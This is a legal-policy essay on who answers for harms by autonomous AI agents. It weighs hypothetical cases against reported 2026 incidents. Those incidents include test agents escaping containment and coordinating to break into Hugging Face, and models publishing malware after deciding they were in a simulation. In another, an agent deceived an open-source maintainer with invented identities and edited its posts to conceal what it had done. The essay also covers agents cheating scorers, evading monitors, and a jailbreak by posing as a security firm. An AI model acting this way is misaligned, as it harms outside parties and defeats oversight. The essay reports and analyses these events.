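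The developer could not have known what he would write, but it does know that people plant such instructions. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that designers should be responsible for foreseeable misuse. They give the example of defamation, where a reasonable designer would know that some people will use a chatbot to damage a reputation. The same reasoning suggests a duty to take reasonable care to make agents resist planted instructions, which is less than the guarantee that Ng objects to.

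In case D, the developer has invented the kitchen firm and a mock supplier's website to test whether the agent can finish office tasks by a deadline. The agent fails to find the prices on the mock site, reaches the internet through a gap in the test set-up and takes a real supplier's price list. Again the agent chose the theft, but here the developer is also the deployer and the user. The choice premise requires someone other than the model's maker, and there is no such person. The foresight premise is also at its weakest, because the developer picked the task, the tools and the network connection, whereas Ng's motor maker loses sight of the motor when it leaves the factory.

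Under Ng's definitions, a law that covers only applications would not apply to case D, even though a real supplier lost its data. *Blenders Versus Bombs* describes applications as implementations "designed to meet particular customer needs", and the test in case D had no customer. Ng's Senate statement also classes a system still under test as technology. The generality premise holds if running a test counts as putting the model to a purpose. Otherwise, the harm came before any use. The deterrence premise holds up somewhat better than the choice premise, because the company is easy to find and can pay a fine. But the fine would punish the company for sealing the test badly, since nobody there decided to steal.

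In case E, forty small fitters share one agent through a buying cooperative. Two years ago, a committee wrote the agent's standing instructions, which are to keep members' price information current and look for savings. The owner's request for prices by Friday is one of several hundred that week. Another member has given the agent his password so that it can reorder his worktops, and the agent uses the password to copy the supplier's confidential list for everybody. The agent combined the request, the password and the instructions into a harmful act, though each was innocent.

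Here it is hard to say who selected the goal. Each member also has little reason to supervise an agent that mostly works for the other thirty-nine. The law has long dealt with people who serve several principals (those on whose behalf an agent acts), for instance by requiring all of the principals to consent. Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that a popular AI agent might have thousands or millions of principals, which makes informed consent from each of them close to impossible. A court could still hold the cooperative responsible as the deployer, so the premises of choice and deterrence are badly weakened but do not fail completely.

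A less formal group than a cooperative might lack even that. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reproduces an abstract in which Shruti Rajagopalan observes that corporations, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question and replace. She argues that AI agents reverse this arrangement because they act without legal status, sometimes with no identifiable human in the responsible position.

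| Case | Who selected the theft | Generality | Choice | Deterrence | Foresight | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The user ordered it | The user | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Unaffected |
| B. The user gave a lawful goal | The agent | Holds | Fails for the theft; the user chose only the goal | Weak: reaches carelessness only | Weakened | Unaffected |
| C. An outsider planted instructions | The outsider | Holds | Holds, but he is not the user | Holds if the law can find him | Somewhat weakened | Unaffected |
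| D. The developer was testing | The agent | Holds if a test counts as a purpose | Fails | Weak: reaches carelessness only | Very weak | Unaffected |
| E. Many users, vague instructions | The agent | Holds | Fails for the theft; the goal has many authors | Weakest: responsibility is spread thin | Weakened | Unaffected |

The last column is the same in every row because a startup pays the same amount to comply whether a person or an agent chose the theft. An agent's choice therefore doesn't refute the cost premise by itself. But the premise also depends on how that cost compares with the harm a rule prevents, and evidence that agents often steal without being asked would raise the estimate of that harm, possibly by enough to refute the premise.

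### Responsibility without a harmful choice

In *AI Is Not A Product*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that the more autonomous an agent is, the less anyone else can be held responsible for what it does. This is the general claim behind cases B and E. At present, he writes, responsibility for AI is fairly easy to divide. The user is at fault for harm caused by misusing a product, and the developer is if the product does harm when used as advertised. Autonomy disrupts this division because an agent stops being a direct proxy for the person it works for. He expects rogue agents, agents that serve many users at once, and agents whose instructions are so vague that they are not clearly acting for anyone.

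Leicht criticizes regulation that treats AI as a product, a broader category than the regulation of uses that the slogan calls for, and some of his criticism helps the slogan's advocates. He agrees with Ball that strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took reasonable care, could paralyse deployment, since nobody can predict in detail what an agent will do. His hardest objection for the advocates to answer is that product rules do not cover systems that a developer runs only internally, as in case D. He counts loss of control over those systems among the most severe risks.

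His heading, that autonomy "breaks causal chains", overstates the argument. In case B the theft would not have happened without the owner's request, so an unbroken chain of causes runs from her to the supplier's loss. But when an agent chooses its own actions, we can no longer infer from a harmful act that somebody decided to do harm. A fraudulent email used to be good evidence of a fraudster, but an agent may now steal a price list only to meet a deadline.

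Ayres and Balkin think the law can work without that inference. They say that much of the law makes liability depend on intent, while AI programs, at least those of 2024, had no intentions in the human sense. A person who acted through such a program might therefore escape liability. To prevent this, they propose that courts could either treat the program as if it intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or disregard intention and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably.

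They anticipate the complaint that this is harsh. The law often requires a guilty state of mind to protect liberty. For example, the U.S. Supreme Court requires prosecutors to show that someone who made an online threat understood that it would frighten people, because punishing people without that proof might deter others from lawful speech. A program has no liberty to protect and won't stop speaking out of fear. This argument works well for the program but less well for the kitchen fitter, who has liberty and might give up useful software if a court could punish her for what it unexpectedly does. Their standard of reasonable care gives her some protection, since it requires only what a sensible person in her position would have done.

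In case B, the proposal would make her answerable for the agent roughly as an employer is for a clerk. Ayres and Balkin argue that people should not get a lower duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay start from experiments in which agents persisted with goals and formed their own strategies. They would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the system a legal person.

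Both proposals make the choice premise unnecessary by allowing the law to hold somebody responsible for a harm that nobody chose. Advocates of regulating uses could adopt that idea, but they have resisted one of its consequences, which is that developers can be held responsible too. Ayres and Balkin include developers because they want rules and standards for "design, training, and implementation".

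### Pay, supervision and punishment

Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, examines how the usual ways of controlling human agents apply to AI agents. He uses AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's proposed test, in which a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify what to sell, to whom, or how. Employers also give human agents vague instructions, and they manage the risk by tying pay to results, supervising the work, and dismissing or suing those who abuse their position.

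Pay works because employees want money, which an AI agent ordinarily does not. A developer might build in something like self-interest, but the agent could then have reasons to put itself before its user, which is the conflict that employers use pay to reduce. Kolt adds that the trouble with AI agents is often incompetence in an unfamiliar situation, which incentives don't fix because they address disloyalty.

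Agents are hard to supervise because they work fast and do so much. An agent can take thousands of steps while its owner sleeps, some of them in fields she knows nothing about, and if she checks every step she might as well do the work herself. Other AI agents could monitor it, but they may share its faults. Monitoring also doesn't fix the problems it detects, so somebody still has to act on them.

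Punishing an agent is even harder, because fines, prison and public disgrace don't deter a system that doesn't value money, freedom or reputation. The owner can switch the agent off, but that may be expensive once a business depends on it, and Kolt notes that some agents might resist.

He claims only that these methods "might not be effective", not that agents are beyond control. Unlike a clerk, software can record everything it does. Its developer can also read the reasoning it writes down between steps, although this may not reflect how it reached its decision, and researchers can run experiments on it that they could not run on an employee. In case B, the log might show within minutes how the agent got the password. An investigator may therefore find it easier to establish what happened, even though a penalty is less likely to prevent it.

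The deterrence premise is about deterring people, but Kolt's points about fines and prison still partly apply to it. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who say that deterrence works on a robot only if somebody encodes the cost of the penalty in its algorithm. The kitchen fitter can't do that, though a penalty can make her restrict the agent, watch it or stop using it. Making the agent itself less inclined to use stolen passwords requires putting pressure on the company that trains it.

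### The agent as a tool

The strongest denial is that none of this matters, because an agent is still a tool. Deven Desai, a professor of business law, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, both at Georgia Tech, make a scholarly version of this argument in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026). They argue that computer science and law use the word "agent" differently. To a computer scientist, an agent is an instrument that extends what its user can do. Software has no agency in the legal sense, they write, and treating it as if it did could lead to legal personhood for programs and shield the companies that run them.

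After its chatbot wrongly promised a passenger a discount, Air Canada tried to avoid liability by suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument. In its roadmap, a16z likewise says that AI "should not serve as a liability shield".

On this view, "the agent chose" is a loose description of what a program did with the access it had. The owner chose to connect an unpredictable program to the internet, give it a deadline and leave it unsupervised. A farmer who leaves a gate open should pay for the crops his cattle eat, even though he didn't decide whose crops they would eat. Likewise, whoever carelessly gave the agent its goal and its access made the harmful choice.

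Security practitioners tend to agree. Global Security Mag collected their comments in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test. Eric Capuano of Black Hills Information Security described an agent with "too much access, too little scoping" and nobody watching the logs, a failure he says every security team has seen with a human contractor. He would give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, block network connections by default, and require human approval before it deletes anything or moves money. Ryan McCurdy of the software company Liquibase said that a business doesn't have to predict every decision an agent makes if it controls which ones the agent can act on. Donald McFarlane, a board member at Xcape, said that AI "does not develop an agenda; its operators do", and concluded that safeguards should address how people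 deploy AI, not who may build it.

These are opinions from people in the industry, some of whom sell such services, but the advice would have worked in case B. A browser that opened only approved websites and could not submit passwords would have left the agent with an unanswered email on Friday morning. Desai and Riedl make a related point about application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed channels through which one program can request data or actions from another. An online shop decides what its API will accept, regardless of the requesting program's goal. They consider such limits arguably stronger than the discipline the law imposes on a human agent. These limits would not stop everything, however. In case E, the supplier's system received a valid password and could not detect that its holder had lent it for another purpose.

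The reply has several strengths. It identifies someone responsible in every case: the owner in B, the developer in D, and the cooperative in E. It also lets penalties change behavior, since people who have to pay for thefts start locking doors. It requires no theory of how the machine works internally. Even proof that agents often steal unasked would not refute it, because the more often they steal, the more careless it is to let one use a browser unsupervised.

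But the reply changes what the owner did wrong. In case A she chose to steal, whereas in case B, according to the reply, she failed to control a system while it did lawful work. Perault's attacker is liable for what he decided to do with the hammer, and a16z's roadmap describes "bad actors" who use AI to break the law. The kitchen fitter is not a bad actor, and collecting prices is not a harmful use. A law that applies to her has to impose duties on access, supervision and testing, which concern how people run a system, whatever they run it for.

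Once the wrong is a failure of control, it also matters who had control. The owner decided what the agent could reach, but the developer's training shaped how it tended to act there. Desai and Riedl accept that a program's behaviour is harder to specify fully when its surroundings are more changeable and it can learn more. They propose, in part, that computer scientists build a duty of loyalty and rules on conflicts of interest into the training that aligns a model with its users' wishes. A small firm that rents an agent can't do this, so even under this defence of the tool view, the people who build models have work to do.

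Calling the owner careless also assumes that she could have been more careful. Suppose she had followed Capuano's advice and the agent had still found a way around it. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, another of the practitioners, warns that an agent able to see the system monitoring it may learn which actions trigger alerts and avoid them, simply to get past an obstacle. If the owner did everything a sensible person would do, she was not careless, so either someone further up the chain was, or nobody is to blame for the supplier's loss.

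Kolt also notes that the law of agency usually makes a principal less liable the less control she has over her agent. If that rule applied unchanged to software, owners could reduce their liability by giving the software more freedom. Defenders of the tool view therefore need a positive duty to keep control, which goes beyond the slogan's original prohibition on harmful uses.

### A motor that picks its own job

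Suppose an electric motor could move around and connect itself to any machine within reach. A carpenter tells it to cut forty planks by Friday. Her saw is blunt, so at night the motor connects itself to the neighbour's saw and ruins it.

A regulator can work out in advance what a blender might do wrong, but not what this motor might do, because the application does not exist until the motor reaches the neighbour's saw. The regulator would need to know how the motor selects machines, which its maker knows most about, and what it can reach, which the carpenter knows most about. Ng's original comparison assumed that the motor stays where somebody bolted it. He never had to argue for this because it is true of real motors. If that assumption fails, the maker can no longer say that another person made the harmful choice.

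The new comparison doesn't support the rules that Ng was attacking. A weak motor might be as likely as a strong one to pick the wrong saw, so horsepower remains a poor guide to this danger. The comparison also doesn't show that the government should license motor makers. A locked gate may cost less than a redesigned motor, and Ng's worry about the dialysis machines still applies.

It also exaggerates the agent's independence. Somebody asked for planks from the motor and prices from the agent in case B, and each found a harmful way to do the task. The rogue system in Ng's hypothetical calculation is an extreme example. A person asks it to reduce carbon emissions, and it decides that the best way is to wipe out humanity. Ng put the chance that a leading system would adopt such a goal within a century at less than one in a thousand, partly because advanced systems already know that people want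 them to obey the law and do no harm.

That estimate is about human extinction and can't be applied to a stolen price list, but the reasoning behind it applies to both. If agents understand that their users want lawful results and act on that understanding, case B will be rare and the choice premise will nearly always hold. However, agents may know what people want and still not do it, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

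## Have agents chosen harmful acts that nobody asked for?

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. They were taking tests of hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, so the cases give little idea of how often agents do this in ordinary work.

An agent can also carry out most of an attack without choosing it. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a group it believed had Chinese state sponsorship had used Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The intrusions succeeded in only a small number of cases. The group's members picked the targets and got Claude to cooperate partly by telling it that it was working for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated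 that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people stepped in for a handful of decisions in each campaign. This is case A, in which the user orders the theft, on a much larger scale. The choice premise holds, and deterrence is hard for the familiar reason that the culprits are abroad and may have a government behind them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had broken into its systems. OpenAI, a customer, contacted Hugging Face the next day to find out whether the intruder had accessed its data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that the intruder was a large group of its own agents.

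OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes what they learned from six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

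The agents were working on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. The agents were told to use only the flaw specified for that exercise and that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure everything the models could do. It also meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

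Many of the exercises unintentionally had no solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the specified flaw is useless in 30 to 40 percent of them, and OpenAI found 198 of the 898 that no model had ever solved. Agents with impossible exercises began looking for other ways to pass. On 8 July, some discovered that they could leave notes for each other in a shared service that OpenAI provided for downloading software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 eventually used the main message board. In five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI calculates that 93 percent of the exercises they discussed were among the unsolved 198.

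On 9 July, the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that looked useful, and asked whether anyone had login details. Another agent found some on the internet the next day. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of the units that process datasets for its live service, collected credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They worked partly from somebody else's rented computing environment, which they had also broken into.

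No person chose Hugging Face as a target. OpenAI had assigned programs on its own machines as the targets, and the agents often acknowledged this in the reasoning they wrote between steps. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The break-in is therefore a real instance of case D, in which a developer's agent harms an outsider during a test.

It is less clear that each of the 700 agents made its own choice. Wijk and colleagues analysed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 25 were acting on an assignment from another agent or a division of labour among the agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, so they may have treated messages from other agents as legitimate instructions, even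 though the instructions did not come from a person.

The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents wanted to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most mainly wanted to know how the automatic scorer worked. This was the main motive for about 60 of the 100 in their sample, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. Most expressed both interests, so the disagreement is largely about emphasis.

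Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would inspect their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they attacked a real company for clues about the scorer. OpenAI had installed no such check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. A developer could hardly have predicted this attack, but it could have predicted that agents given impossible exercises would try to cheat. OpenAI itself calls this kind of cheating a long-standing problem.

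The agents also knew they were going too far. One wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulation of a real person. Such misgivings rarely changed what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that reported the hacking to a human or thought about doing so, and found between three and six.

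Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. This fits the other evidence, since the agents were looking for information and damage would not have helped them, but a company is still harmed when it loses its credentials.

The findings about motive are less certain than the numbers of agents and messages. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that took part in the attack, do most of the reading. They found that it made mistakes and warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They had no time to check the classification of motives closely. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report, though they say they disclosed any important removals.

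### A spreadsheet in May

OpenAI traced the behaviour back to more ordinary work than hacking exercises, which a defender of Ng's position might argue would naturally lead agents to hack things. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. After a long search for alternatives, it tried to break out through the software download service and failed. A few days later, another agent needed a protein database that it could not reach, and left a note asking other agents to upload it. A third, looking for the same file, used a login that a Hugging Face user had accidentally made public.

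These tasks are close to case B, where the kitchen fitter asks only for trade prices, but no customer was involved because OpenAI was still training the model.

Training also rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that had to set a particular time on a social media post, though the site had no function for this. The agent took administrator control of its machine and changed the time, and the training process counted this as a success. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found the trend only afterwards, by searching old records with better methods, but Ng's motor maker has no comparable records to search. If a developer's own training makes an agent more likely to get around obstacles, and the developer can measure the change, the foresight premise is weaker than it looked in case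 B.

### Real companies in place of fictional ones

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude got into the systems of three real organisations. Claude again had to capture a flag by breaking into another machine, but this time the exercises prescribed no method and set no limits on where to look. Anthropic told Claude that everything was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment.

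In four runs, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, found the real company, extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

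A newer model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in a public code library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Before publishing the package, Claude had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. It had gone to some trouble to register an account, at one point trying to find money for a phone number, and Anthropic concedes that this fell short of how the model should behave.

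In the last case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later determined that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but that it would need more testing to be confident.

These cases are weaker evidence of unrequested acts than the attack on Hugging Face, because somebody had asked for a break-in and Claude targeted the wrong victim after its operator misinformed it. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, and found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. That is a fair description of the research model, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well because that model continued after noticing that the company was real.

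Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't show how Claude usually behaves when it comes across a real system, because Anthropic did not report how many of the other runs had a working internet connection. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident at the end of July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the challenge. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21 percent) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol. Most of them came from one long effort by a single agent, so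 the number of runs is a better guide to how often agents acted this way.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent had also mistaken two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in names and keywords.

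AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, points out that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Some of the prompts were faulty and led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. This looks like the Hugging Face case, but impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation, because in some of AISI's runs the agent behaved the same way when it had everything it needed for a legitimate solution.

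AISI says it does not yet know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, it was not knowingly lying to a real person. But nobody had told it to lie to anyone, inside the exercise or outside it, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task.

### Ng's estimate and the claim about accidents

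These incidents do not test Ng's 2023 estimate that a leading AI system had a less than 0.1 percent chance of adopting a goal that involves wiping out humanity within a century. The agents were trying to finish exercises people had given them, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have been willing to do anything worse.

The incidents weaken one of Ng's reasons for the estimate, that advanced systems already know what people want from them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew this, but that knowledge was not enough to make them act on it. Many of them wrote that the attack was outside their assignment or ethically doubtful, and then joined it. Ng's imagined carbon-cutting system likewise picks a terrible means to an acceptable end. It would do far more harm, though, and an agent's refusal to restart a stranger's servers is some evidence that agents become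 more reluctant as the harm grows.

Ng also relied on Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI was already very good at avoiding accidental harm. When he wrote, most systems did little more than answer questions, and the claim may have been true of them. It is not true of the agents in these tests. In the 2026 incidents, the agents stole credentials, published malware and tried to deceive a stranger without any malicious expert taking part. There is less evidence about whether the claim holds for the agents that companies sell.

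### Ordinary commercial use

No company or institute has published a rate of unrequested harmful acts in ordinary commercial use. AISI sees no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym exercises with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product, and found that agents' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall to less than one percent of its earlier level. OpenAI also offers customers a second model that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried it on.

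These results support Ng, because they suggest the same model is far safer inside a well-designed application. But they are a company's early findings about its own products, and they express the improvement as a ratio. If an agent misbehaved in one run in ten, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in a thousand, and a service that handles millions of tasks a day would still see thousands of cases daily. The true rate for office work could be much lower than any figure from these tests, because few customers give an agent an impossible hacking exercise and several days to work on it. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had longer to think.

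The known incidents are not a representative sample either. Companies found them by searching, often after someone else's disclosure, and some victims never noticed anything. After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern", though it accepted that the risk was no longer hypothetical. AISI's report followed within days and added a third organisation, with models from the same two developers. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, which would help show whether the incidents were separate accidents.

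Hugging Face, the victim, announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. That order of events is hard to reconcile with the suspicion of some commentators, mentioned by Out-Law, that it was a publicity stunt by companies eager to show how powerful their products are.

### Failures of containment

Many security specialists see these events as a series of ordinary management failures. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signals.

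OpenAI's own chronology supports them. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. The staff on duty traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop them. The agents then overloaded the software download service, which went down on 4 July. The next day, investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the flaw they had used, wiped the service and allowed the tests to resume on 7 July, but agents were leaving each other notes again a day later.

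The other organisations made simpler mistakes. Anthropic and Irregular did not check whether their machines were offline. AISI chose to allow internet access, did not monitor the runs live, and admits that it was too slow to reconsider this as models improved. Better precautions would probably have prevented most of the damage, and in each case an identifiable organisation could have taken them. This supports the view that the people who run a system are responsible for what it can reach, which Capuano and other practitioners held about agents in general.

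Weak containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked anybody. The agents also had to find a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, so OpenAI had not simply left them with access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and the company plans to change training as well as strengthen containment. The two explanations are compatible, since people at OpenAI decided to run the test and to restart it after a warning, and the agents decided to attack Hugging Face. A prosecutor or a court would have to focus on the decisions to run and restart the test, because people made those.

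## Can laws against harmful conduct reach an act nobody asked for?

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a POLITICO journalist asked Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, what would count as a meaningful penalty for an AI cyberattack. Delangue said that penalties should be fair given the damage and the risk, but that much of the legal framework already exists. He thought the law on cyberattacks already works well, and that the main task is to enforce it and adapt it to AI. Townhall, a conservative opinion site, printed the exchange in an article against new AI rules.

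Perault makes a similar claim about existing statutes, but Delangue's carries more weight because he was the victim of an attack that no person ordered. However, he also runs a platform for open models, which gives him reasons to dislike rules on developers. Whether he is right depends on the branch of law. Criminal law usually requires proof of what somebody intended, while civil law often makes people pay for harm they cause even without that proof.

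### Criminal intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Wire fraud requires an intent to defraud. Gervais and Nay set out the four guilty states of mind that American criminal lawyers commonly distinguish: purpose, knowledge, recklessness (knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk) and negligence (missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed). Even extreme carelessness is not enough for hacking or wire fraud.

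In June 2026, President Trump ordered federal prosecutors to use these laws against criminals who use AI. Section 4 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers. This includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" for a later criminal or unlawful purpose. The section adds no offence, and it describes a person who uses an agent as a tool. It fits case A, where the kitchen fitter orders the theft, and the espionage group that used Claude.

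The CFAA doesn't fit case B, where the owner asks only for the supplier's prices and the agent finds the leaked password by itself. The agent took the price list, but a court can't convict it, because the CFAA applies to people and companies. The owner didn't know the password existed, so she can hardly have broken in intentionally, and the developer's staff had never heard of the supplier. There may be nobody to convict, even though what happened to the supplier looks like a crime.

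The attack on Hugging Face raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. A court can attribute an employee's intention to a company, but no OpenAI employee seems to have intended to enter Hugging Face's systems.

Gervais and Nay suggest that prosecutors look at the decision to deploy the agent instead of the moment of harm. A company that runs an agent in a risky setting without adequate safeguards, knowing it may cause harm, could be reckless even if it didn't foresee the particular harm. Their experiments are meant to show what companies can now be expected to know. In 50 trials, they gave an agent a programming task and made its tools fail in up to four ways at once. The agent never swapped its goal for an easier one. It succeeded most often when everything was failing, because it then abandoned the broken tools and tried a completely different approach. In 100 simulated negotiations over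 a software licence, agents invented budget limits and costs that their instructions didn't mention.

These experiments are small, and an AI coding agent designed and ran them with little human steering, so they are weak evidence of how often agents do harm. But as more such results become public, companies will find it harder to claim they didn't know about the risk. That claim would be especially hard for OpenAI to make, since it resumed its tests after a clear warning.

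Recklessness is enough for a conviction only if Congress has defined the offence that way. One part of the CFAA covers damage that a hacker causes recklessly, but the access must still be intentional. Legislators would probably need to create a new offence to punish a reckless deployment. Gervais and Nay propose one modelled on reckless endangerment, which covers creating a serious risk even if nobody is hurt. They warn that a broad version would discourage useful work, and they want criminal law to remain a backstop. That seems sensible, because few people would want to imprison the kitchen fitter, and the gap in criminal law matters less if somebody has to pay the supplier.

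### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Victims can also sue under the CFAA if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year. Amazon used this right in November 2025 to sue Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes a shopping agent called the Assistant. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its agents were not welcome in the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation and barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

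The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order during the appeal and threw it out on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* calls this the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents may use online platforms on their users' behalf. The judges' reasoning depends on how Comet works. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), when a customer asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Only the customer's own browser exchanges data with Amazon.

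The judges therefore had to decide who "accesses" Amazon's computers, and by elimination they settled on the customer. They ruled out the Assistant because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (opinion quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), and Perplexity because its servers never contacted Amazon's. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for shopping with an AI browser.

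In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), and on 10 September the court refused (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then continued in the lower court with an amended complaint. At a hearing in November, the judge suggested that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). On 1 December, the lower court dismissed some of Amazon's claims but let those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The appeals ruling stands, but it settled only whether Amazon could have an order before trial.

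Perplexity's customers asked the Assistant to shop, so the dispute isn't about an unrequested act. But if an agent is a tool and its user does the accessing, as the judges reasoned, then the statute gives the supplier in case B nobody to sue. The kitchen fitter "accessed" the supplier's computer, but without the intent that the statute requires. The agent's developer may have had the better chance of preventing the theft, but under this reasoning it didn't access anything.

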